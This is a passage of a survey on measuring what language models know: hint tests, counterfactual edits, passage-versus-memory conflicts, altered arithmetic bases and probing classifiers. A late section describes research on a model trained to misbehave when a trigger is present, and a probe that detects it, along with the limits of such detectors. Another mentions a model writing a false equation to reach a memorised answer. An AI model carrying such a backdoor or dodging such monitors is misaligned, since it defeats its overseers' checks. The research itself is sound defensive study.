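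### When following the hint is reasonable

The objection about ambiguous tasks applies to hints too. When a prompt contains an expert's opinion or an answer key, it is unclear whether the model should use it, and a person might well defer to a Stanford professor on an unfamiliar subject. Some of the traces that Chua and Evans quote fit this reading. In one, a Qwen model worked out that the answer was A, noted that the format of the examples pointed to C, and decided to follow the format because it took that to be the task.

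The equivalent of clarifying data would be to tell the model that the hint may be wrong. If it then stopped switching to the hinted answer, the original prompt was probably ambiguous, but if it kept switching, it would be relying on a cue it had reason to distrust. Chua and Evans did something similar in one condition, where they included a worked example with a wrong label and warned that some labels might be wrong. Models still sometimes switched to the wrong answer, and the Gemini reasoning model acknowledged the example's influence in 49% of the cases where it switched.

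## Changing the facts: counterfactual inputs and conflicts with memory

A hint test adds a cue to the prompt without changing the right answer. Testers can also create a counterfactual input by editing a fact or rule in the prompt so that the right answer changes. If the model switches to the new answer, its answer depends on the edited information. If it repeats the old answer, it relies on something the edit didn't change, such as a surface cue or a fact in its weights.

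### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to items from ten existing test sets. In one item, the model must judge whether the argument that school uniforms emphasise class divisions supports the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. Replacing "worn" with "banned" turns the argument from one against the claim into one for it.

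An item's edited versions form its contrast set. The editors worked without looking at any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. The main score is

consistency = sets with every answer right, including the original item / all sets.

The table shows four of the ten tasks. The models were among the best of their time, and developers had fine-tuned each one for its task.

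| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Consistency is lower partly because it requires the model to get several answers right at once. If the film-review model's errors on original and edited reviews were independent, it would get both right in 0.938 × 0.842 = 79% of pairs, which is close to its actual score.

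In the last row, the parser's consistency is below chance. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Choosing between the two words at random would give a consistency of 25%, and unrelated errors would give about 30%. The parser's 17% suggests that it often chose the same word in both sentences. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it had learned which word usually goes with "with" and mostly ignored the rest of the phrase.

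The edits might simply have made the items harder. To check, the researchers did four of the tasks themselves. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models lost 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same tasks. As with hint tests, a model that passes may still have faults that the edits didn't cover.

### Replacing the answer in a passage

When a model repeats its old answer, a contrast set doesn't show whether the answer came from memory or from a surface cue. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, focused on memory by changing only the answer in a supporting passage:

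1. Select questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. One example asks whom the United States fought in the First World War.
2. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly when it has the original passage, which says that the country declared war on Germany.
3. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the data set, such as Taiwan.
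4. Ask again, and record whether the model gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

The memorization ratio is then

M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about edited passages. It gives the original answer 40 times, the substitute 100 times and another answer 60 times. The ratio leaves out the 60 other answers, so it is 40 / (40 + 100), or about 29%. A model that gave five original answers, five substitutes and 190 others would therefore have a ratio of 50%, even though the edit mostly led it to give neither answer.

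The main experiments used T5, a text-generating model that the team fine-tuned on questions with retrieved passages. T5's ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in that data, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. For answers that appeared in the data, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

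Models fine-tuned with less relevant passages gave the original answer more often, presumably because the passages had been of little help in training. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio on fine-tuning questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also improved accuracy by 4 to 7 points on unedited questions unlike those in training.

Some of the "other" answers resulted from how the passages were edited and the answers scored. The scoring required an exact match, so "the astros" did not count as "the Houston Astros". Human graders found the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages they checked, compared with 91% of the originals. But nearly half of a sample of 40 "other" answers from T5 did not appear in the passage at all.

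### First establish what the model remembers

The second step of the procedure has a serious weakness, because a model given the original passage can answer "Germany" by reading it, even if it has never learned whom the United States fought. When "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" in the passage, it answers "Taiwan" the same way. The memorization ratio counts this as a case where the model followed the text over its memory, even though it had no memory of the answer.

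This can distort the result considerably. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the original passages but has memorized only 30 of the answers. With edited passages, it gives the original answer to 15 of those 30 questions and the substitute answer to the other 85. The ratio is 15% overall but 50% for the memorized answers. The same problem affects the comparison between T5's 27.1% on familiar answers and 1.5% on unfamiliar ones. T5 may have followed the text more readily on unfamiliar material, or it may have memorized fewer of those answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that a very low ratio can include questions whose original answer the model never learned.

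A tester therefore has to check what the model remembers before showing it the passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, asked each model about a fact in several wordings and kept the fact only if the model took the same position every time and rejected the alternatives. This excludes many lucky guesses but also facts that the model remembers weakly, so the results apply mainly to firm beliefs. Some of those beliefs may be wrong, so a tester who wants to know whether a passage can displace *knowledge* also has to check them against an outside standard.

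### When models follow the text

Later studies found very different rates of reliance on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorization ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another for a model trained to read many passages at once. The model relied on its memory more when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often.

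The quality of the false evidence also seems to matter. Longpre and colleagues swapped only a name in each passage, so other details could still point to the original answer. Xie and colleagues (2023) had a model write fluent passages supporting the false answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models followed these passages 96% of the time, and attributes the disagreement between the two studies to the better evidence. This is plausible, but the studies also used different models and ways of selecting questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the writing.

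*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were less persuasive on facts that change or that people dispute. One might expect a model to give up its answer most easily on such facts, since its training data will have contained several versions of them. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed also predicted persuasion better than its popularity did. This is a problem for systems that retrieve documents to keep a model up to date, because they need the model to follow the text on changeable facts.

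### Counterfactual conditionals

A prompt can also introduce a false premise as a supposition rather than a claim. A reader of "If cats were vegetarians" can work out what would follow while still accepting that real cats eat meat. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) used such sentences to test whether models can set aside learned facts. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to two endings, "fish" and "cabbages".

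The table shows how often three of the five models tested preferred the ending that fits the hypothetical world, across a large set of generated sentences. The cat sentences are an example from this set.

| Context | Right ending | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first sentence | fish | 31.5% | 47.2% | 14.7% |
| Because cats are carnivores… families would feed cats with | fish | 29.5% | 26.5% | 2.5% |
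| If cats were vegetarians… families would feed cats with | cabbages | 53.7% | 61.4% | 71.3% |
| If cats were vegetarians… in reality, families feed cats with | fish | 51.9% | 57.3% | 28.0% |

The third row suggests that all three models could reason from a false premise to some extent, but a model could also prefer "cabbages" after any sentence that mentions vegetarians, because the two words tend to appear together. The fourth row tests this by keeping the word "vegetarians" in a sentence that describes the real world. GPT-2 and RoBERTa hardly changed their preferences, so the word probably explains most of the effect for them. GPT-3 mostly returned to "fish". It did less well on a small set of hand-written sentences, where its preference for the hypothetical ending fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

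In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced "cats" with "pets", which have no typical diet, so that GPT-3 could not rely on memory. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so "In fact, people feed the pets with" should end in "fish". After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should end in "cabbages". GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of the generated "if" sentences and 32.2% of the "because" sentences, compared with 73.8% without a first sentence. The grammar had some effect, but the presence of words like "vegetarians" had a larger one.

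The models also tended to handle the hypothetical premise better when they had learned the real fact better. Li and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more text about such facts, including hypothetical text, so the models may be repeating familiar patterns. If so, even a correct answer to a "what if" question may depend partly on memory.

### Changing the rules of a task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the assumptions behind whole tasks. They reasoned that a model with a general procedure for addition should be able to add in base 9 as well as base 10. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 46 and 35, one adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the last digit is 2 and the 1 is carried. Then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 82 instead of the 81 it would be in base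 10.

A sum can show whether a model is adding in base 9 or base 10 only if the two bases give different answers, and 12 + 23 is 35 in both. An early version of Claude, answering without step-by-step reasoning, got 99.8% of Wu and colleagues' sums right in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, so most of those sums must have had different answers in the two bases.

A model might fail because it ignored or misunderstood the instruction about the base, so the researchers added a simpler comprehension check that asked for the number after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. The table gives GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step.

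| Base | Comprehension check | Two-digit addition | Addition after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 passed 90% of the checks in base 9 but solved only 39% of the sums, so misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of the errors. In base 8, a single worked example raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3% with the same weights. GPT-4 evidently had most of what it needed for base 8 but did not reliably apply it when given only the instruction.

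Part of the remaining gap may reflect difficulty, since base 11 needs an extra digit symbol and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10. Difficulty does not explain that pattern, which suggests that familiarity mattered.

Wu and colleagues found that performance also dropped on ten other tasks. When they told GPT-4 that a version of Python numbered list items from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. When they swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 still passed every comprehension check about where the pieces stood.

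On most tasks, though, models still did better than chance under the changed rules, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do better under the changed ones. The researchers therefore don't treat reasoning and reciting as mutually exclusive. A model may have a partly general procedure and also rely on memorised answers or habits that fit only the usual case.

### How newer models do

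GPT-4's scores are from 2023 and are weak evidence of how well current models add in base 9. More recent work with unfamiliar bases also shows that results depend heavily on the number of attempts. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, using numbers of up to ten digits. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but on average they failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems. Multiplying long numbers is hard in any base, so it is unclear how many of those failures were due to the unfamiliar base.

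A DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first try, but 98% within 32 tries. There are nearly 600 possible sums, and guessing would rarely find the right one in 32 tries, so the model could do the calculation but seldom did so on its first try.

Other recent tests measure how often models give the old answer, which is better evidence of memory than a low score. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples. Larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted, but still gave the ordinary arithmetic answer more often than chance.

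*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses maths problems so that a model must find a quantity the original problem supplied. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the answer to the reversed problem was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then produced a false equation to arrive at 20. Models gave the original answer more often on older benchmarks, which were more likely to have been in their training data.

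*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests a habit of reasoning instead of a remembered answer. It gave nine recent models riddle-like problems that had no trick, so the literal answer was right. The models still treated these as trick questions in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to the missing trick in most cases, but each of the other models treated the problems as trick questions in more than a third of trials. As with hints, some of these errors may come from a sensible reading of an ambiguous prompt.

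Open-ended questions are harder to score. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked six frontier models questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100. The score combines how well the answer supports each causal step with how well it meets a list of requirements for the question, so it isn't comparable with accuracy in base 9, where a model either sets aside the usual rule or doesn't. The only judge was GPT-5.4, which may have favoured GPT-5.5 because both come from the same developer.

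### Which source should the answer come from?

Longpre and colleagues treat "Taiwan" as the right answer once the passage names Taiwan. This makes sense for a reading exercise, or for a system that supplies documents newer than the model's training data. But a student who asks the same question to learn history needs "Germany", even if the passage comes from a faulty web page. They acknowledge this problem in a test with absurd replacements, in which a passage might have the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven. A model that gives the original answer in such a case may have good reason to doubt the passage.

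Sun and colleagues kept the underlying facts fixed and varied which source the task required the model to use. In some tasks it had to use only the passage, in some only its own knowledge, and in others it had to report both views. Each passage agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if the model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the pull of Mars and an implausible one to a dance party.

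When GPT-5.2 had to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When it had to rely on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its knowledge. The model thus used the passage when it should have ignored it, and also departed from the passage when it should have followed it. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the pattern. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence.

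The fall to 33.7% is less alarming than it looks because the plausible contradictions came from data sets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer. The scoring counted only the model's earlier answer as right. A model that changed its answer after reading a sound passage would have failed to follow the instruction, but its new answer might have been just as good.

Whether a remedy helps depends on whether the passage or the model's memory should decide the answer. Adding an explanation to a plausible contradiction improved performance when the passage should decide and reduced it when memory should. Training a model on edited passages, as Longpre and colleagues did, could make it more likely to repeat false information from a document. Sun and colleagues add that blindly following the context could make models more vulnerable to malicious instructions in the text they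 read.

A standard for what a model should know therefore has to specify which source the task calls for, as well as which facts the model should have. Suppose a passage names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model asked what the passage says should answer "Sydney", but in a geography quiz it should answer "Canberra". If asked to fact-check the passage, it should mention both and explain the conflict. Grading all three answers against a database of correct capitals would count the faithful report as ignorance.

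Automated judges can make this mistake even with the right instructions. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The task was only to answer from the passage, and a model repeated the advice accurately. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the response wrong because the advice was harmful. On 50 responses, its chance-corrected agreement with a human marker was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans. In a test of conflicts with memory, such a judge can mark a model down for following a text that conflicts with the judge's own memory.

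## Reading knowledge from internal states with probes

When a model answers "Sydney", its output doesn't show whether "Canberra" was present earlier in the computation. Researchers look for such information by training probes, which are small classifiers, on the model's hidden states. A probe can be trained to predict any property that someone can label, such as a word's part of speech, the country a question is about, or whether the model's answer will be right. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and other properties from word vectors. Much of the debate about interpreting probes concerns grammar, because linguists had already labelled large amounts of text, but most of the arguments apply to facts too.

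### A probing experiment

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran a typical experiment on ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo has a bottom layer of word vectors, which ignore context, and two layers above it that take the rest of the sentence into account. The experiment had five steps:

1. **Choose a property.** The researchers chose part of speech and used text in which linguists had given every word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun".
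2. **Collect hidden states.** They ran ELMo on the text and saved each word's hidden state at one layer. ELMo's own weights stayed fixed.
3. **Train the probe.** The probe learned to predict each word's tag from its hidden state alone, using about 40,000 sentences.
4. **Test it.** They measured its accuracy on sentences that it had not seen.
5. **Compare layers.** They repeated the procedure with hidden states from other layers.

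The simplest probe is linear:

probabilities of the tags = softmax(Wh + b).

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row per tag, and b is a list of constants. To score a tag, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in that tag's row of W and adds up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. ELMo's hidden states have 1,024 numbers, so this probe has about 46,000 weights. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million weights and can also detect combinations of signals.

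The linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% from its second. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The same kind of probe still got 96.3% when Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights.

Detecting small differences between layers also takes a lot of data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest running a pilot study and then collecting enough examples to keep the likely error in each score below half the observed difference. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers and an error of five points, their formula gives about 40,000 examples. But it seems to undercount the possible probes, because it multiplies the number of weights by the number of values each can take, although the weights vary independently. With the full count, it would give over 70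 million examples. Their case studies support the advice better than the formula does, because the recommended sample sizes gave adequate statistical power.

### Diagnostic classifiers

Older papers often call probes "diagnostic classifiers", a name from the title of a 2016 workshop paper by Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) developed the idea in a longer paper, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained small networks to read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and output the result, then studied how the best network computed it.

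The researchers compared two possible strategies for evaluating nested arithmetic expressions. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately, so after reading "(5 − ((2 − 3" the network would hold the value of the current bracket, −1. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression, so the network would hold 5 − (2 − 3) = 6. The researchers trained one linear probe to predict the bracket values from the network's hidden states and another to predict the running totals. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the bracket values, and the second probe's had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals.

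Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly followed the cumulative strategy. The fit was poor for some kinds of nested brackets, and the predicted totals changed gradually where the true ones jumped. The comparison may also have favoured the cumulative strategy. The network computed its answer as a linear function of its last hidden state, so its training already encouraged hidden states from which a linear function can compute a total.

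### Does the probe find the property or learn it?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. Suppose a tester trains a probe to predict a country's continent from hidden states for questions about that country. If the hidden states only identify the country, the probe can still learn from its training labels that France is in Europe. It will then do well on new questions about France even if the model doesn't encode which continent France is in. The tester can prevent this by testing the probe only on countries that are not in its training data.

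Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears:

| Word in context | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| dogs *run* | verb | adjective |
| a long *run* | noun | adjective |
| *dogs* run | noun | verb |

Nothing about English makes "run" an adjective, so a probe can get the control tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Probe selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

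selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on control tags.

If a probe gets nine out of ten real tags and four out of ten control tags right, its selectivity is 50 points. Another probe that gets nine right on both has a selectivity of zero, and its success with the real tags could be entirely due to memorisation. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
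|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained only a tenth of a point on the real tags but nearly 22 points on the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of its ability to memorise while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, did not reliably help.

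The first contextual layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its higher accuracy may come from making the word itself easier to identify, which helps with tagging, rather than from representing parts of speech better.

Accuracy on the control tags depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe, which complicates the method. The same linear probe labelled 71% of the control tags correctly on one layer and 65% on the other. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. In one of its experiments, a prompt-based probe was the least selective of three, but another experiment indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states can't contain anything that helps with random labels. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a probe memorised the answers.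 Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

### Measuring effort with description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. One may find a simple pattern after a few hundred examples, while the other memorises thousands of words one by one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring this effort by description length, which here is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Lovering and colleagues later used description length to compare features.

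In the online version, the sender again works block by block and sends the first block without any help from a probe. The total is

bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible tags, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe after i blocks. With 45 tags, each label in the first block costs about 5.5 bits. If the property follows a simple pattern in the hidden states, the cost per label soon drops close to zero.

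Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, because a word vector identifies the word but not its context, and only the real tags depend on context. But the random tags took 75% more bits to encode, since the probe had to learn them separately for each word.

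A second version of the measure counts the bits needed to send both the probe's weights and the labels, and removes units that the probe doesn't need. For the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two versions agree well, so the same regularity in the hidden states seems to let a probe learn from little data and work with few units.

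Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The probe's random starting point determined whether the first or second contextual layer had the higher accuracy, but the first always had the shorter description. Description length still depends on the type of probe and the amount of data, so a figure such as 96 kilobits is useful only for comparisons on the same labels.

### The argument for the best possible probe

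Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the advice to keep probes simple. If the aim is to find out how much information the hidden state h contains about a property Z, they argue, the right measure is the mutual information I(Z; h), the same quantity as in Harding's first criterion. No one can calculate the remaining uncertainty, H(Z | h), but a probe gives an upper limit. If its predictions cost C bits per label on average, then H(Z | h) can't be more than C, and so

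I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − C.

For example, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits in their data. Their best probe on BERT's hidden states left 0.23 bits, so those states contain at least roughly 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe that left 0.50 bits would have given a lower limit of 3.11. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so there is no reason to weaken the probe deliberately. On this view, there is also no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure in the hidden states.

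They object to control tasks for a similar reason. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors those that memorize poorly, although memory is a large part of knowing a language. They prefer to compare the hidden states with a reduced version that keeps only the word's identity. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) found the two kinds of control almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

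The same mathematics has a more troubling consequence. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, and no computation can add information about a property that its input lacks:

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; sentence).

If every sentence also produces different hidden states, as seems very likely, no information is lost and the two sides are equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information a sentence contains about its own grammar. That depends on the language, so the result would be the same for a good model, a bad model, or no model.

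This measure gives even stranger results for factual knowledge. Australia has only one capital, so the word "Australia" determines which city it is. A model that had never encountered Canberra in training would therefore have complete information about the capital, as long as its hidden states preserved the country's name. A powerful enough probe, with enough training data, could learn to map that name to the capital.

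In practice, the probes were far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. The probes extracted more information about part of speech from BERT in only five languages, and the gain was at most 9% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT's estimated advantage was −0.13 bits, which is impossible in theory and shows that even the best probe they could train missed information. They conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they don't offer a way to measure it.

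### Information that a limited reader can use

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) accepts the mathematics but argues that probing should not aim to measure mutual information. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable version. Likewise, a model can do useful work by making the information in a sentence easier to extract.

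They measure this with V-information, a theory of usable information from Xu and colleagues (2020). The V stands for a set of allowed readers, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the average cost per label for the best reader in that set:

H_V(Z | h) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Z | h) over all readers f in V.

Usable information is H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h), the reduction in uncertainty about Z when the readers in V are given h. If V includes every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. If V includes only simple readers, a model can increase usable information by processing the sentence, even though it can't increase mutual information.

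Researchers usually compare hidden states with a baseline, such as plain word vectors, by subtracting one probe's score from the other's, which can be misleading. Suppose that 90 of 100 words have only one possible tag and the other 10 have two equally likely ones. A probe given only the word gets about 95 right. If a hidden state contains the right tag for the 10 ambiguous words and nothing about the others, a probe on that state might get 40 right with some lucky guesses. Subtraction would put the hidden state 55 points behind the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

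Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both sources:

conditional score = performance with baseline and hidden state − performance with baseline alone.

In the example, the combined probe gets all 100 right, so the conditional score is 5 points.

Conditional probing helped settle the question about ELMo's layers. In a simple comparison, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about part of speech than the word vectors, and the second had 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Hewitt and Liang were partly right that the first layer's lead came from easier access to the word itself, but a small lead remained. In RoBERTa, which has 12 contextual layers, part-of-speech information absent from the word vectors lasted into much deeper layers than the simple comparison had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, the choice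 of method made no difference.

Whether information is usable depends on what is meant to use it. A linear probe is convenient, but the model's later layers are nonlinear and may be able to use information that the probe can't extract. They may also make no use of information that the probe extracts easily.

### Information that a model has no use for

Early studies often took a successful probe as evidence of how a model does its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this assumption in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models to do natural language inference on data in which a given property could not help. The properties were the tense of the main verb and whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

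For tense, they kept only the training examples in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense. Because tense no longer varied, it could not help a model tell which hypotheses followed from their premises. They made two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. The sets contained between 43,178 and 102,452 examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of the original data of the same sizes. They then probed each model's sentence vectors using separate sentences in which the property did vary. The words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences didn't appear in its test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising those words.

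The table shows the probe's accuracy for one of the four models, a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors: property varied | Pre-trained word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: property varied | Random word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
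| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant in training made almost no difference to the probes' scores, and the gap was at most three points in the other three models. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, since the scores fell sharply when the models started with random ones. Even then, the probes did better than chance, and varying the property in training again made little difference.

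The software that identified tense and number for this sorting agreed with existing labels for only 88–89% of sentences, so some variation probably remained in the supposedly constant sets. The researchers' synthetic experiment doesn't have this problem. They made up strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and a second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a *c* at a random place after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so the *c* revealed nothing about the right answer.

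A recurrent network learned this task perfectly, but a probe could still predict from its hidden states whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps details it doesn't need.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove the information by training the network against a second classifier that detected the *c*. That classifier's accuracy dropped to about chance, but this was poor evidence that the information was gone, because a new classifier trained afterwards on the same network's hidden states was right at least 94% of the time.

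The experiment doesn't show that training put the *c* into the hidden states. Voita and Titov found that a probe could still tag 95.7% of words correctly using a version of ELMo with random weights above its word vectors, so networks can pass on a lot of information about their input without learning to. The networks in Ravichander and colleagues' study were also much simpler than current language models, but the conclusion probably applies even more strongly to current models. They learn to predict all kinds of text, so tense is useful to them somewhere, and finding it in a hidden state is weak evidence that it affects a particular answer.

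### What high and low scores support

A high score on new examples is good evidence that this kind of probe can recover the property, or something closely correlated with it, from those hidden states. If the probe is simple and does much worse on a control task, it is less likely that the score comes mainly from what the probe itself learned in training. With a suitable baseline, a tester can also say that the property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. To claim that the model uses the information, the tester has to change the hidden states and see whether the model's answer changes. Amnesic probing does this by removing the information a probe has found.

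Researchers disagree about what a low probe score means. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the information was absent. Ravichander and colleagues write that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, which is reasonable if the aim is to rule out an explanation of how a model does its task. But a low score can also mean that the probe was trained on too little data, was applied to the wrong layer or word, or was too simple for the form in which the model holds the information. For example, a model may still have the fact even if a linear probe can't decode "Canberra" from one hidden state.

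In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a probe's low accuracy doesn't justify concluding that a property is absent. By their definition, probing alone doesn't explain a model's mechanism, and they recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for causal tests. They also ask researchers to use the simplest adequate probe, report control tasks and results for all layers, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds and data splits.

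They see a stronger case for using probes to detect a state than to explain it. Their example is an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model trained to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger. The researchers took the average difference between the model's hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They then scored new prompts by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. The score separated prompts with and without the trigger with an AUC above 0.99, meaning that a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random one without it more than 99% of the time.

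The researchers attribute this success to the two groups of hidden states being so different that many other directions would also have separated them. The difference might be less clear in a model that came to misbehave without such deliberate training. A low score from a detector would then be weak evidence that the model was safe.

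## Comparing what is encoded with what is said

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", but a probe can tell from its hidden states that "Canberra" is right. Many researchers would say that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that models may encode the right answer to a question and still consistently give a wrong one. The distinction matters because a developer might bring out hidden knowledge with better prompts or decoding, but would have to add missing knowledge through training or documents. To test whether a model has hidden knowledge, researchers have to measure what it encodes and what it expresses on the same scale.

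### Knowledge as ranking

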